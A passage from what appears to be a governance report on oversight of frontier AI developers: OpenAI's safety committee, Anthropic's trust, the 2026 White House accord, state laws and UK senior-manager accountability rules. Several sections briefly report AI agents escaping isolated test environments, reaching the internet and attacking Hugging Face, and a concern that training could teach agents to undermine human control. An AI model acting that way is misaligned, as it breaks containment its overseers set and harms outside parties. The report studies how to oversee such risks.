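Anthropic's arrangement looks more exposed to a repeat of OpenAI's 2023 dispute. The trust can act only by changing the board, which is closer to what OpenAI's directors attempted then than to what OpenAI's committee can do now. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's founders and employees could defeat the trust by voting, whereas Altman's supporters had to threaten to leave. Being able to vote would make a similarly chaotic week less likely, but the trust would be weakest when the founders and staff united against it.

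### Two delays, and an attack that the committee may not have seen coming

The best evidence that the committee affects releases comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Kolter testified in May 2026 that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for more data before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain found this encouraging but noted that nobody outside knows which models the committee delayed, or why.

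The absence of pushback may mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee asked only for delays that management didn't much mind. We would learn more from a dispute in which the chief executive wanted to release a model and the committee refused, but Kolter didn't describe one in his testimony.

OpenAI's worst incident so far, in which its models attacked Hugging Face in July, happened during an internal test rather than a release. On 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. In effect, OpenAI left the people on duty to decide whether to stop the tests.

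The committee had the formal power to intervene, because its remit covers model development as well as release, but it would have had to know about the warnings. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee the investigation of the attack, which is useful but comes after the damage. A committee can do little with its power to stop a model unless staff have clear instructions about when to contact it.

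### Who ordered the pauses of 2026

The Preparedness Framework's stop rule was first seriously tested in August, when OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, might be close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI paused some of the training and testing, and on 18 August it announced new safeguards and a revision of the framework. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August and then classified Astra as Critical, before publishing the revision.

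Whether OpenAI broke its rule depends on what it means to "specify" safeguards. The company had listed measures for Astra, such as isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger encryption, and could argue that this was specific enough to resume. The critics reply that OpenAI had promised to write the standard into the framework before any model got that far, and was instead improvising under pressure. The critics' reading fits the text better, and the timing matters because a company that writes a standard after seeing the model is likely to write one the model can meet.

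A second pause followed in September, after a model reached the live internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor model, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

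The committee's part in these decisions is unclear. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post from 18 November, uses "we" for the decisions to pause training and hold back the model. It adds that the company's safety determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee. Going by this wording, the committee could have ordered the September pause, approved it or heard about it afterwards. The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes accept a delay, but weak evidence of independent oversight, because a chief executive can order a pause without any committee.

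The same caution applies to Anthropic, which also paused some of its work in 2026. Such a pause would count as a success for the trust or the board only if one of them had ordered it or insisted on it against management's wishes. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will slow down the development of frontier models only if the rest of the industry does too. If so, trust-elected directors who wanted a long pause would have to argue against the company's stated strategy.

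The September incident suggests that the staff on duty should have the authority to stop a run without asking anyone, while the committee decides whether training may resume. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began to look at it three minutes later. No committee of part-time directors can react that fast. The committee is better placed to decide on resuming, since that decision can wait a few days and the people who want to resume are usually the ones who built the model.

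### Paul Christiano joins the committee

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), to its board and the safety committee. He had worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and was advising the US government on technology, according to Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. He had also been one of Anthropic's first trustees, which suggests that few people have the expertise for such posts.

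In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, and said these numbers reflected his own beliefs, not the output of a precise model.

He worries because companies may soon automate AI research. AI systems that do research would then build better versions of themselves, perhaps faster than anyone could work out how to align them. He also thinks that current training, which rewards AI agents for scoring as high as possible, could teach them to undermine human control, and that recent incidents have made this more than theoretical.

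Christiano said his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge OpenAI and every other developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results". That standard is hard to apply to his own committee, because outsiders mostly can't verify its decisions. He did write that the other members, the board and the company's leadership were taking the issues seriously.

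The appointment also helps OpenAI meet one of its conditions. Within a year of the restructuring, at least one director besides Kolter had to serve only on the non-profit's board. Shortly before Christiano joined, Not For Private Gain noted that OpenAI had not yet named anyone. Christiano attends the company's board as an observer without a vote, so he appears to qualify. The memorandum refers to a "current" director of the non-profit, and Christiano was not a director when OpenAI signed it. Still, it would be odd for California to object to a newcomer with more relevant expertise.

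### Independence, expertise and staff

Apart from Kolter and Christiano, the people who run OpenAI's non-profit also sit on the board of the company it controls. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors in this position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Two directors who joined both boards in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI. The non-profit owns 26% of the company, a stake worth close to $200 billion, so it also gains financially when the company sells its models.

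OpenAI's main answer to the conflict of interest is a rule that directors may consider only the mission when they decide on safety. Directors who sit on both boards must also take a yearly course on their duties, taught by the company's compliance officer and outside lawyers. These measures don't remove the conflict, but they give directors a legal reason to vote for a delay and give the attorneys general a basis for asking questions. Even the critics at Not For Private Gain called the result a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal (*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring*, 2025).

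At Anthropic, the doubts are more about the founders than the customers. The founders helped select the first trustees, which Frazier thinks could either protect the mission or raise questions about the trustees' independence. Because the trust controls the board, Anthropic is exempt from some of the stock exchange's rules, and it has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating and corporate governance committee. Anthropic responds in its filing that the co-founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". That may well be true, but Anthropic is in effect asking the public to trust the seven co-founders.

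OpenAI's committee now looks stronger on expertise. Kolter and Christiano can both read a technical safety report and see what is missing. On Anthropic's committee, Narasimhan has useful experience running a company in an industry where regulators routinely demand evidence of safety before a launch, and Liddell knows government. Neither has a background in AI research, so Anthropic's committee probably depends more on what the staff choose to explain.

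The most serious gap at OpenAI may be a lack of staff. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anybody works full-time for the committee, whose members are all part-time, and the non-profit had no chief executive. At the trial Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the non-profit as a "grantmaking organization". The committee could fix this itself, since the non-profit's board makes the final decision on which resources it reasonably needs. If the committee has never asked for staff, the memorandum isn't the cause of the gap.

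According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI replied that the team still existed. Critics regard the Frontier Governance Framework as a watered-down version of the older Preparedness Framework because it drops several commitments, including the one to stop development at the Critical risk level. OpenAI (2026) answers that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and that the newer document only applies parts of it to legal requirements. The difference still matters because OpenAI faces penalties in California for breaking commitments in the newer document, but not for breaking those that appear only in the older one.

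Yoshino and Lemos propose a stricter standard for both companies. They sit on the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its decisions about posts on its platforms, so they know the approach they recommend well and have an interest in it. They want overseers to have secure funding and fixed terms, to be removable by the company only for good cause, and to publish reasoned decisions. OpenAI's committee can make binding decisions but doesn't publish its reasons, and Anthropic's trust doesn't decide on models. Publishing every decision could reveal security weaknesses, and reviewing a release can't take weeks, as reviewing a social media post can. But a short yearly account of how often the committee met, what it asked for and which models it delayed would reveal very little to an attacker.

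### What a small organisation could copy

OpenAI's halt clause is one sentence long and costs nothing to adopt. Organisation B, the start-up with two founders and one outside director, could write into its articles that the outside director can block any model release on safety grounds, even if the model passes the firm's own tests. The founders would still outvote the director on everything else. Since they might also be able to vote to remove the clause, B should require an investor's consent to any change to it. The investor would then partly fill the role that California's attorney general fills for OpenAI.

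B could copy two other terms. The outside director should receive all the safety information that the founders receive, without having to ask. If the director wants another week of computing time for a test and the founders think it unnecessary, the director should get it, within a budget that they agree in advance.

The events of 2023 are a reason for B to prefer this narrow veto to a power to dismiss a founder. Losing one of its two founders could put a firm of 40 people out of business, so everybody would know the director would never use that power. A director can refuse a single release and still work with both founders the following week.

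Organisation C, the volunteer project, has no stockholders whose profits it would need to ignore, but its members may have other reasons to hurry, such as a doctoral student's need for a publication. C could simplify OpenAI's rule and forbid whoever decides whether a release is safe from considering anyone's career or deadline. One of the three outside researchers who read C's risk assessment would be a good person to make that decision.

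Other parts of the two arrangements require size or money. A start-up can't assemble an advisory group from several departments, and a trust with its own class of shares needs expensive lawyers and five suitable people willing to serve. Constantin reported that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs. B might be able to afford a similar percentage increase, but it couldn't keep somebody on duty around the clock to read the alerts, so it would need software that automatically stops a test when something looks wrong.

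Larger companies also attract more public attention. Kolter's two delays became public through questioning in court, with reporters present. Nobody is likely to question B's outside director that way, so B would have to publish its number of delayed releases without being asked.

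## The White House accord and the laws of California, New York and Illinois

OpenAI and Anthropic each designed their own arrangements, but both have also promised to meet a common standard. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies (Google, Meta, Nvidia, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The name reflects an order Trump signed the same day, telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traces the idea to Mark Zuckerberg, who began thinking about a pact during a state dinner the week before. This is a little surprising, because his company, Meta, had refused to sign the EU Code, which covers many of the same topics.

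Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, came to the White House meeting but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

### Four layers of control, but no risk owner

The news agency ANI quotes most of the accord's text. In the first layer, the company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use, with particular attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It must also make sure that its models don't hack or enter other systems in unintended ways. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* connects this wording to the incidents that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had disclosed. In the second layer, an internal team checks that the controls work and that any problems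 get fixed. An outside auditor or evaluator then examines the same controls independently. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on the findings.

Suppose organisation A, the company of 2,000 people, has software that raises an alarm whenever a model under test connects to the internet. The software and the people who read its alarms are the first layer. The internal team stages a fake escape to see whether the alarm goes off. The outside auditor stages another without warning anybody. The committee learns that the second alarm took six hours to reach a person, and asks the chief executive when the delay will be reduced.

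The layers resemble the four responsibilities in the EU Code, with one large gap:

| Responsibility | EU Code, detailed arrangement | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Executives who run research or product | No one in particular |
| Support and monitoring | At least one executive without product duties | An internal team, which may report to anyone |
| Assurance | Internal audit or equivalent, with outside help "as appropriate" | An outside auditor or evaluator, always |
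| Oversight | A board committee or another suitable independent body | An independent board committee |

The accord is stricter about outside auditors than Measure 8.1 of the Code, but it doesn't make any executive responsible for a model's risks. If A's model helps somebody attack a hospital, the accord identifies who should have checked, audited and supervised the controls, but not whose job it was to prevent the attack.

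An older promise came closer to this. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and other companies promised to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" for managing severe risks, according to ETO AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Their promise did not mention an auditor or board committee, so the two documents complement each other, and a company that followed both would have most of what the Code describes.

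### What the accord leaves open

The accord is 308 words long and uses "should" throughout, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical commentary. It doesn't define a frontier model or an independent auditor, so a company may choose its auditor, pay it, and perhaps buy other services from it. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* sees the free choice of auditor as an advantage because it avoids the delays of government licensing. But the institute also asks who would decide whether a company's controls are "robust", and whether a company with a good audit could still face government action.

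The signatories expect the four layers to give the public confidence, but none of them involves publishing anything. A company could keep the auditor's report, and even the auditor's name, to itself. The public would then have to take the company's word that somebody else had checked its work.

The accord also does not prescribe a method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. The companies are to meet regularly and agree on standards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning their own standards body, without government oversight, which they hope to launch by early 2027 (The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*). If the plan succeeds, the same companies will write the standard, hire the auditor and appoint the committee. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, Tom Wheeler (2026), a former chair of the US communications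 regulator, objects above all that the companies can define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

The original text had no deadlines. The White House supplied some on 3 December, after officials met the signatories, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports:

- By 31 December 2026, each company forms its internal team, hires an outside auditor and announces a process for putting internal controls in place.
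- By 31 January 2027, each company has minimum standards for those controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each company "will aim" to have its independent board committee meet and review compliance with the accord.

The accord's timetable is in an odd order. The auditors start a month before the companies need to have minimum standards, so they may at first have little to audit against. The board committee, which is supposed to supervise everybody else, comes last and has the softest wording. IANS's *Pichai backs White House AI safety accord* (2026) reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, compared the accord to the financial controls of large corporations. At a listed American company, however, the board's audit committee hires the financial auditor so that management doesn't choose its own examiner. Under the accord, management will probably have chosen the AI auditor before the committee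 first meets.

The companies could repair this cheaply by letting the committee confirm or replace the auditor at its first meeting.

### Whether the Federal Trade Commission could enforce a promise

The accord creates no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise it (Mondaq, *Trump’s AI Accord*). Trump called it "morally binding". Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under President Biden, called it "laughably toothless" (WBOI, *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI*, 2026). She also told ABC News that self-regulation by big technology companies had been "a proven failure" (*Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026).

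But Khan also argued that existing laws apply to AI companies. The FTC, the American consumer protection agency, enforces a ban on deceptive business practices, and a company that breaks a public promise may have deceived its customers. The Cato Institute, which is usually much friendlier to business than Khan, thinks this could give the accord some force.

Under the FTC's policy since 1983, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The promise of "robust" controls would be hard to enforce because nobody can say exactly when a company has broken it. The word "should" is also a problem, since it makes the statement a recommendation rather than a promise. The accord ends more firmly, though, by stating that "each of our companies are committed to doing this".

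The December deadlines make an FTC case easier. If a company announces in January that an outside auditor has tested its controls, but the auditor has only read a summary, the claim is specific and false. The FTC would still have to show that the claim mattered to customers, which seems plausible for a hospital or bank choosing between two models. A case would be harder against a company whose board committee never meets, because the company could reply that it had only promised to aim for a meeting.

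Even a clear case would produce results slowly. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception. It obtains an order that forbids the practice, and can seek fines if the company breaks the order. Facebook, now Meta, settled charges of deceiving users about privacy, and the resulting order became final in 2012. In 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion over allegations that it had violated that order.

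The Federal Trade Commission confirmed in September that it was investigating several AI companies, and Baker Botts, in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), expects it to compel testimony from executives. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of a White House task force that is considering how existing liability law applies to AI. DiResta writes in *The Federal Trade Commission's Current Approach to AI Regulation* that the agency avoids legal theories it thinks would burden innovation but still pursues companies for deceptive claims about their AI products. Pursuing a false claim about an audit would fit that approach. Khan is sceptical because the agency would be investigating chief executives who have private lunches with the president.

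Without clear limits on enforcement, an administration could also punish a company it dislikes for breaking a vague promise and leave a friendly one alone. The Cato Institute worries that the government hasn't said which sanctions it may use, or whether they could include export controls that keep a model off the market.

Shareholders offer another route, because they can sue a listed company that misleads them about something important. Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Nvidia have long been listed, and the share tickers in Reuters' *Des responsables de l'administration américaine ont rencontré jeudi les signataires de l'accord* show that SpaceX and Anthropic now are too. American courts tend to dismiss such suits when the statement was vague or only expressed a hope, so this route has the same weakness as the FTC's.

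### The boards of Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI

AI Central's claim that every frontier laboratory already has board-level oversight of AI is overstated if such oversight means a committee with a specific duty to oversee AI safety. For the four signatories not yet discussed, the table shows which committees came closest to having that duty before the accord, and who controls the votes. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and appears in its place on the White House's December list.

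| Company | Closest board committee before the accord | Control of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Google (Alphabet) | Audit and compliance committee, responsible for risk in general | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, slightly more than half |
| Meta | Audit and risk oversight committee, and a separate privacy committee | Mark Zuckerberg, about 60% |
| Nvidia | Audit committee, responsible for risk in general | Nobody; Jensen Huang has about 4% |
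| xAI (SpaceX) | No safety committee that the public knew of | Elon Musk, a large majority |

In 2024 the investment firm Trillium, a shareholder in Google's parent company Alphabet, had already asked the company to add oversight of AI to the charter of the board's audit and compliance committee. The board opposed the proposal, and it could not pass without the two founders' support. Decisions about dangerous capabilities stayed with councils of managers, such as Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, which is named in the company's safety framework.

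A reorganisation at Google in September 2026 made the internal part of this arrangement look weaker. The company moved a responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind, its AI laboratory, into global affairs, which also handles lobbying. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that some staff feared the team would lose independence and become less able to find risks in new models. The move separates the team from the people who build the models, as the EU Code calls for in risk monitoring, but a lobbying department has its own reasons to prefer favourable findings. If this team became the accord's second layer, the board committee would need to hear from it directly.

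xAI's framework of August 2025 planned to give each major risk, such as cyberattacks or loss of control, its own risk owner. That would fill the gap in the accord. However, xAI has since become part of a rocket company, whose directors have many other things to supervise.

By early December the accord had led to dates for committee meetings, which the companies had to hold by the end of January. An easy option is to add AI to the duties of an existing audit committee, whose members must already be independent under stock exchange rules. At Alphabet, the same few directors would then oversee accounts, competition law, privacy and models that might help people make biological weapons. A separate committee would have more time for AI, but at least one member would need to understand the subject.

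Independence in these rules mostly concerns jobs and money. Under Nasdaq's rules, a director is not independent if, for instance, the company has employed them in the last three years or paid them more than $120,000 in a year for something other than board service. A director can pass this test and still owe the seat to the founder. At Meta, Zuckerberg can decide almost any board election, so a director who blocks an important model can expect to lose the seat at the next annual meeting. Nvidia's directors are safer because Huang would need other shareholders' support to remove them.

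Meta's 2019 settlement with the FTC also shows how to protect a committee from a founder. It required an independent privacy committee whose members are chosen by a separate nominating committee, and Zuckerberg can't remove them on his own. An outside assessor examines the privacy programme and reports to the committee. Zuckerberg and the compliance officers who run the programme must regularly certify to the FTC that the company is complying, and they can be personally penalised for a false certification.

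The system required by the FTC's order closely resembles the accord's four layers, but adds enforcement and the executive missing from the accord. Zuckerberg has worked under such a system for years. Whether it made users' data much safer is disputed, and in 2023 the FTC accused the company of failing to comply fully with the order. But the agency could make that accusation only because the terms were binding. A company that wants its AI committee to be credible could copy the order's rules on appointing and removing members without waiting for a regulator.

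A board committee can also create legal duties that its founders didn't intend. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's highest court allowed a lawsuit to proceed against the directors of an ice cream maker whose contaminated products killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety. Directors of a Delaware company must at least try to monitor its most important risks, and for an AI developer those probably include what its models might do. Once a committee receives a written warning, its members will find it much harder to claim that they didn't know.

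### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed exactly a year before the accord, applies its main duties to "large frontier developers". They must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. New York passed its RAISE Act in 2025 and amended it in 2026 to bring it close to California's law.

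| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Revenue that triggers the main duties | More than $500 million a year | More than $500 million a year |
| Internal governance | The framework must describe it | The framework must describe it |
| Executive must certify compliance | No | No |
| What must reach directors | Certain staff concerns, every quarter | No comparable rule |
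| Regular outside audit | No | No |
| First report of a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

California requires a developer to describe in its framework how it institutes "internal governance practices" to make sure that the rest of the framework is carried out. A company can satisfy this with a board committee, a risk officer or something else, but breaking its own framework is a violation. If a developer writes that its risk committee reviews every release, and then releases a model without a review, California's attorney general can seek a penalty. If it had written only that "senior leaders" consider the risks, there would be much less to enforce. The law therefore gives developers a reason to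 be vague, although public criticism may push them the other way.

California had earlier considered a bill that came much closer to personal responsibility. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to designate senior staff responsible for compliance, have the chief technology officer or a more senior executive sign a yearly statement of compliance, and undergo a yearly outside audit. SB 53 contains none of these requirements. New York's original bill also required developers to designate senior personnel, but the amended act largely follows California's more general wording. The accord's signatories later voluntarily promised an auditor and a committee.

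SB 53 has one valuable rule about directors. A large developer must give employees who work on catastrophic risks a way to report concerns anonymously, and must tell the employee who made a report each month what it is doing about it. Every quarter, the developer must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. An officer or director accused of wrongdoing in a report doesn't receive that report.

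Suppose a researcher at A thinks that the team chose an easy test for biological weapons because the release was late. Under the accord, the board's committee would hear about this if the internal team or the auditor noticed and passed it on. Under SB 53, the researcher's concern reaches the directors even if every manager disagrees with it. The directors will then mainly have to work out who is right, and the outside auditor could help them.

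Illinois' SB 315 resembles the California and New York laws but appears to go further by requiring an outside audit, which would make the accord's third layer a legal duty. Developers should check the enacted text for its thresholds, penalties and dates, which may not match California's. Even two laws as similar as California's and New York's differ fivefold in how quickly a developer must report most serious incidents.

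### How a revenue threshold treats organisations A, B and C

California's SB 53 applies to developers that use enough computation to train a model, and it requires more of those with higher revenue. A developer with revenue below $500 million is an ordinary "frontier developer", which must publish a short report with each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It doesn't need a framework, so it doesn't have to describe its governance. The law's civil penalty applies only to large developers, so there is little means of enforcing the duties of smaller ones.

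| Developer | Status under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| A, with sales of $600 million and a model above 10^26 | Large frontier developer |
| B, with sales of $20 million and a model at 2 × 10^25 | Not covered |
| B, with the same sales, $1 billion from investors and a model above 10^26 | Frontier developer, with the lighter duties |
| The same, after a company with sales of $10 billion buys control of B | Large frontier developer |
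| C, which trains small models on borrowed machines | Not covered |
| C, after fine-tuning somebody else's very large model | Not covered, because C itself used little computation |

The fourth row follows from the law's treatment of affiliates. A developer must add the revenue of any company that controls it, that it controls, or that has the same owner. A minority investor's revenue counts only if the investor has control. A cloud company could therefore own 30% of B without changing B's status, whereas under the EU's definition B would have to include 30% of the investor's staff and turnover.

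The American compute threshold is also ten times the European one. If B had a model at 2 × 10^25 operations, the EU would presume that the model posed a systemic risk. B would then have to name an executive to monitor the risks if it signed the Code, but it would have no duties under California's SB 53.

SB 53 has no general exemption for non-profits or universities. Its revenue test counts all gross revenue, not just AI sales, so a private university with a large hospital and several billion dollars in annual revenue could pass it. If that university trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, it would probably count as a large frontier developer, while a start-up with the same model, a billion dollars in the bank and little revenue would not. The start-up would be the more dangerous of the two if it intended to sell the model quickly. No university is close to the compute threshold.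 New York's original bill avoided the problem by excluding accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they were doing academic research.

The accord has no size threshold and no version for organisations without a suitable board, such as B and C. This affects them only if they sign.

### Whether small developers should be exempt

The first argument for a revenue threshold is fixed costs, which small firms also cited in objecting to the EU Code. AI Central argues that the accord's signatories already have safety teams and board oversight, and would gain if Congress required everyone else to build them. Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, seems to share some of this suspicion. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he questioned the sincerity of AI companies that want safety rules while also seeking exemptions from competition law. The Cato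 Institute adds that the signatories are setting standards that may later bind smaller firms, which have no say in them.

Revenue is also a practical measure. It appears in a company's accounts, so the authorities can check it easily, and it gives a rough idea of how many people use the models. A company with $500 million in sales can also afford a compliance department.

But a developer that reaches 10^26 operations can afford a risk officer and an audit even more easily than one at the EU threshold. At the same rental prices, its training run costs about $140 million to $210 million, excluding salaries and failed attempts.

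California's revenue test also lags behind the danger a model poses, because it uses revenue from the previous calendar year. Suppose a laboratory spends 2026 training a model and sells nothing. In February 2027 it releases the most capable model in the world, and by December it has earned $2 billion. It becomes a large developer only in January 2028, so it can operate without a published framework throughout 2027, when outsiders know least about its model.

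New York's original bill would have covered this laboratory because it applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, regardless of revenue. The amended version replaced this spending test with a revenue test, which made the two states' laws easier to follow together but gave up a better measure. Newsom made a related point when he vetoed SB 1047, warning that a law focused only on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security because smaller models might be equally dangerous. The following year he signed a law that kept the same compute threshold and added a revenue test.

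The stronger argument for exempting small developers therefore applies to those whose models are small or unremarkable, and a compute or capability threshold already exempts them. For firms that train models with more than 10^26 operations, a spending test combined with simpler duties for firms with few staff would be fairer than a revenue test, and neither measure would burden C.

Congress could settle the matter for the whole country. The accord allows that it may one day "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The Cato Institute noted in October that some proposals in Congress also combine internal safeguards with independent verifiers, but it named no bill that would require a board committee. According to Baker Botts, the administration has repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping federal legislation. If Congress copied the accord into law, it would have to decide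 what a developer like B, which has one outside director, should do, and who would count as the board at C.

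## Personal accountability rules in finance and what they achieved

The White House accord calls for an auditor and a board committee, but it makes no executive responsible for a model's risks. By contrast, British financial law has assigned specific duties to named people since 2016, first in banks and later in most other financial firms, and regulators can fine those who neglect them. In the United States, chief executives of listed companies have had to certify their companies' accounts since 2002. Both sets of rules are old enough to have produced some evidence of their effects.

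### How the British regime works

The Senior Managers and Certification Regime was a response to the financial crisis. A parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that senior bankers had avoided blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA)'s *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) quotes the commission's verdict that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". The PRA, part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets.

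At a bank, the regime for senior managers works like this:

1. The regulators define senior management functions, such as chief executive, chief risk officer and chair of the risk committee.
2. They also publish a list of prescribed responsibilities, for example for whistleblowing or outsourcing. The bank must give each of these to one of its senior managers.
3. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, a document setting out what that person answers for.
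4. The bank combines this information in a responsibilities map, which shows how it is run and where any gaps are.
5. The bank checks that a candidate is honest and competent, then applies to the regulator, which must approve the person before they start.

Managers are liable under a "duty of responsibility". To penalise a manager, the regulator must prove that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for the activity concerned, and that the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. Parliament originally wanted managers to have to prove that they had acted reasonably, but dropped this requirement before it took effect.

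Firms must certify every year that staff below senior manager level who could do significant harm are fit for their jobs. Basic conduct rules apply to almost everybody else. Senior managers have stricter conduct rules, one of which also requires them to take reasonable steps.

The case most relevant to AI concerns TSB, a British bank that moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018 and locked many of them out of their accounts. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620 for relying on a supplier's assurances that it was ready to run the system without checking them well enough. A head of research who approves a release because the testing team says the model is fine could make the same mistake.

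### Limited-scope, core and enhanced firms

Banks and insurers face the full regime, with some relief for small ones. The FCA divides the firms that it alone regulates into three tiers, and the FCA Handbook sets out which parts apply to each:

| | Limited scope | Core | Enhanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical firm | A shop that arranges credit for its customers | Most asset managers | An asset manager with more than £65 billion under management |
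| Approved senior managers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Statement of responsibilities | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Duty of responsibility | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prescribed responsibilities | No | Yes | Yes |
| Responsibilities map | No | No | Yes |

A very small firm may need only one approved senior manager, who writes one statement of responsibilities and is liable for failing to take reasonable steps. Under the FCA Handbook's *Senior managers and certification regime* (2024), limited-scope firms don't have to work through the list of prescribed responsibilities, but most must still divide their significant responsibilities clearly. Credit unions, which are often very small, also need only one senior manager.

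Small firms therefore get less paperwork but no exemption from personal liability. The EU Code instead gives small developers looser rules on who may check whom.

A firm may also choose a stricter tier, as the FCA's *SM&CR categorisation for solo-regulated firms* explains, and the FCA can require a firm below the thresholds to meet the enhanced standards. An AI regulator with this power could put a 50-person laboratory in the top tier if its model was dangerous enough. Neither the EU's headcount test nor California's revenue test allows this.

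### Changed behaviour, according to the firms

The most favourable evidence comes from the PRA's 2020 evaluation, which surveyed a balanced sample of 140 firms and received answers from about 120. Of the senior managers who replied, 94% said the regime had meaningfully improved the industry's behaviour, and 96% of firms' governance units agreed. Nearly all firms had integrated the regime into their normal work to some extent. Some gave examples, such as better handovers between senior staff and clearer board responsibilities.

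The survey's main problem is that firms were answering the authority that approves their managers, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) itself advised caution for that reason. The question also asked for an opinion about the whole industry, which is easier to judge kindly than a specific event at one's own firm. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objects that the survey covered less than 10% of the roughly 1,500 firms that the PRA regulates, but this matters less because 120 well-chosen firms can represent 1,500 quite well.

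The PRA could also cite a survey by the independent Banking Standards Board, which asked bank staff whether their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. The share who agreed rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. This is better evidence because staff had less reason to give flattering answers. But the first survey took place in the year the regime began, so the results don't show what staff thought before then, and more banks took part over time.

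The FCA's earlier *Senior Managers and Certification Regime Banking Stocktake Report* drew on interviews with 45 people at 15 firms, according to Behavox's *FCA Releases SM&CR Banking Stocktake Report* (2019). Such interviews can show how managers understand their duties, but not whether firms fail less often.

None of these reviews compares firms under the regime with similar firms outside it. The regulators could have tried this, since banks joined in 2016 and most firms supervised only by the FCA joined at the end of 2019. A comparison of complaints or rule breaches in the years between would have been rough, because banks differ from financial advisers, but more informative than another survey.

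### What the regulators counted

The regime changed how supervisors work. In its letters to firms after important meetings, the PRA increasingly asks which senior manager is responsible for fixing a problem. In 2019, about 70% of its supervisors said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account. The letters are firmer evidence than that figure, because the supervisors were judging their own tool.

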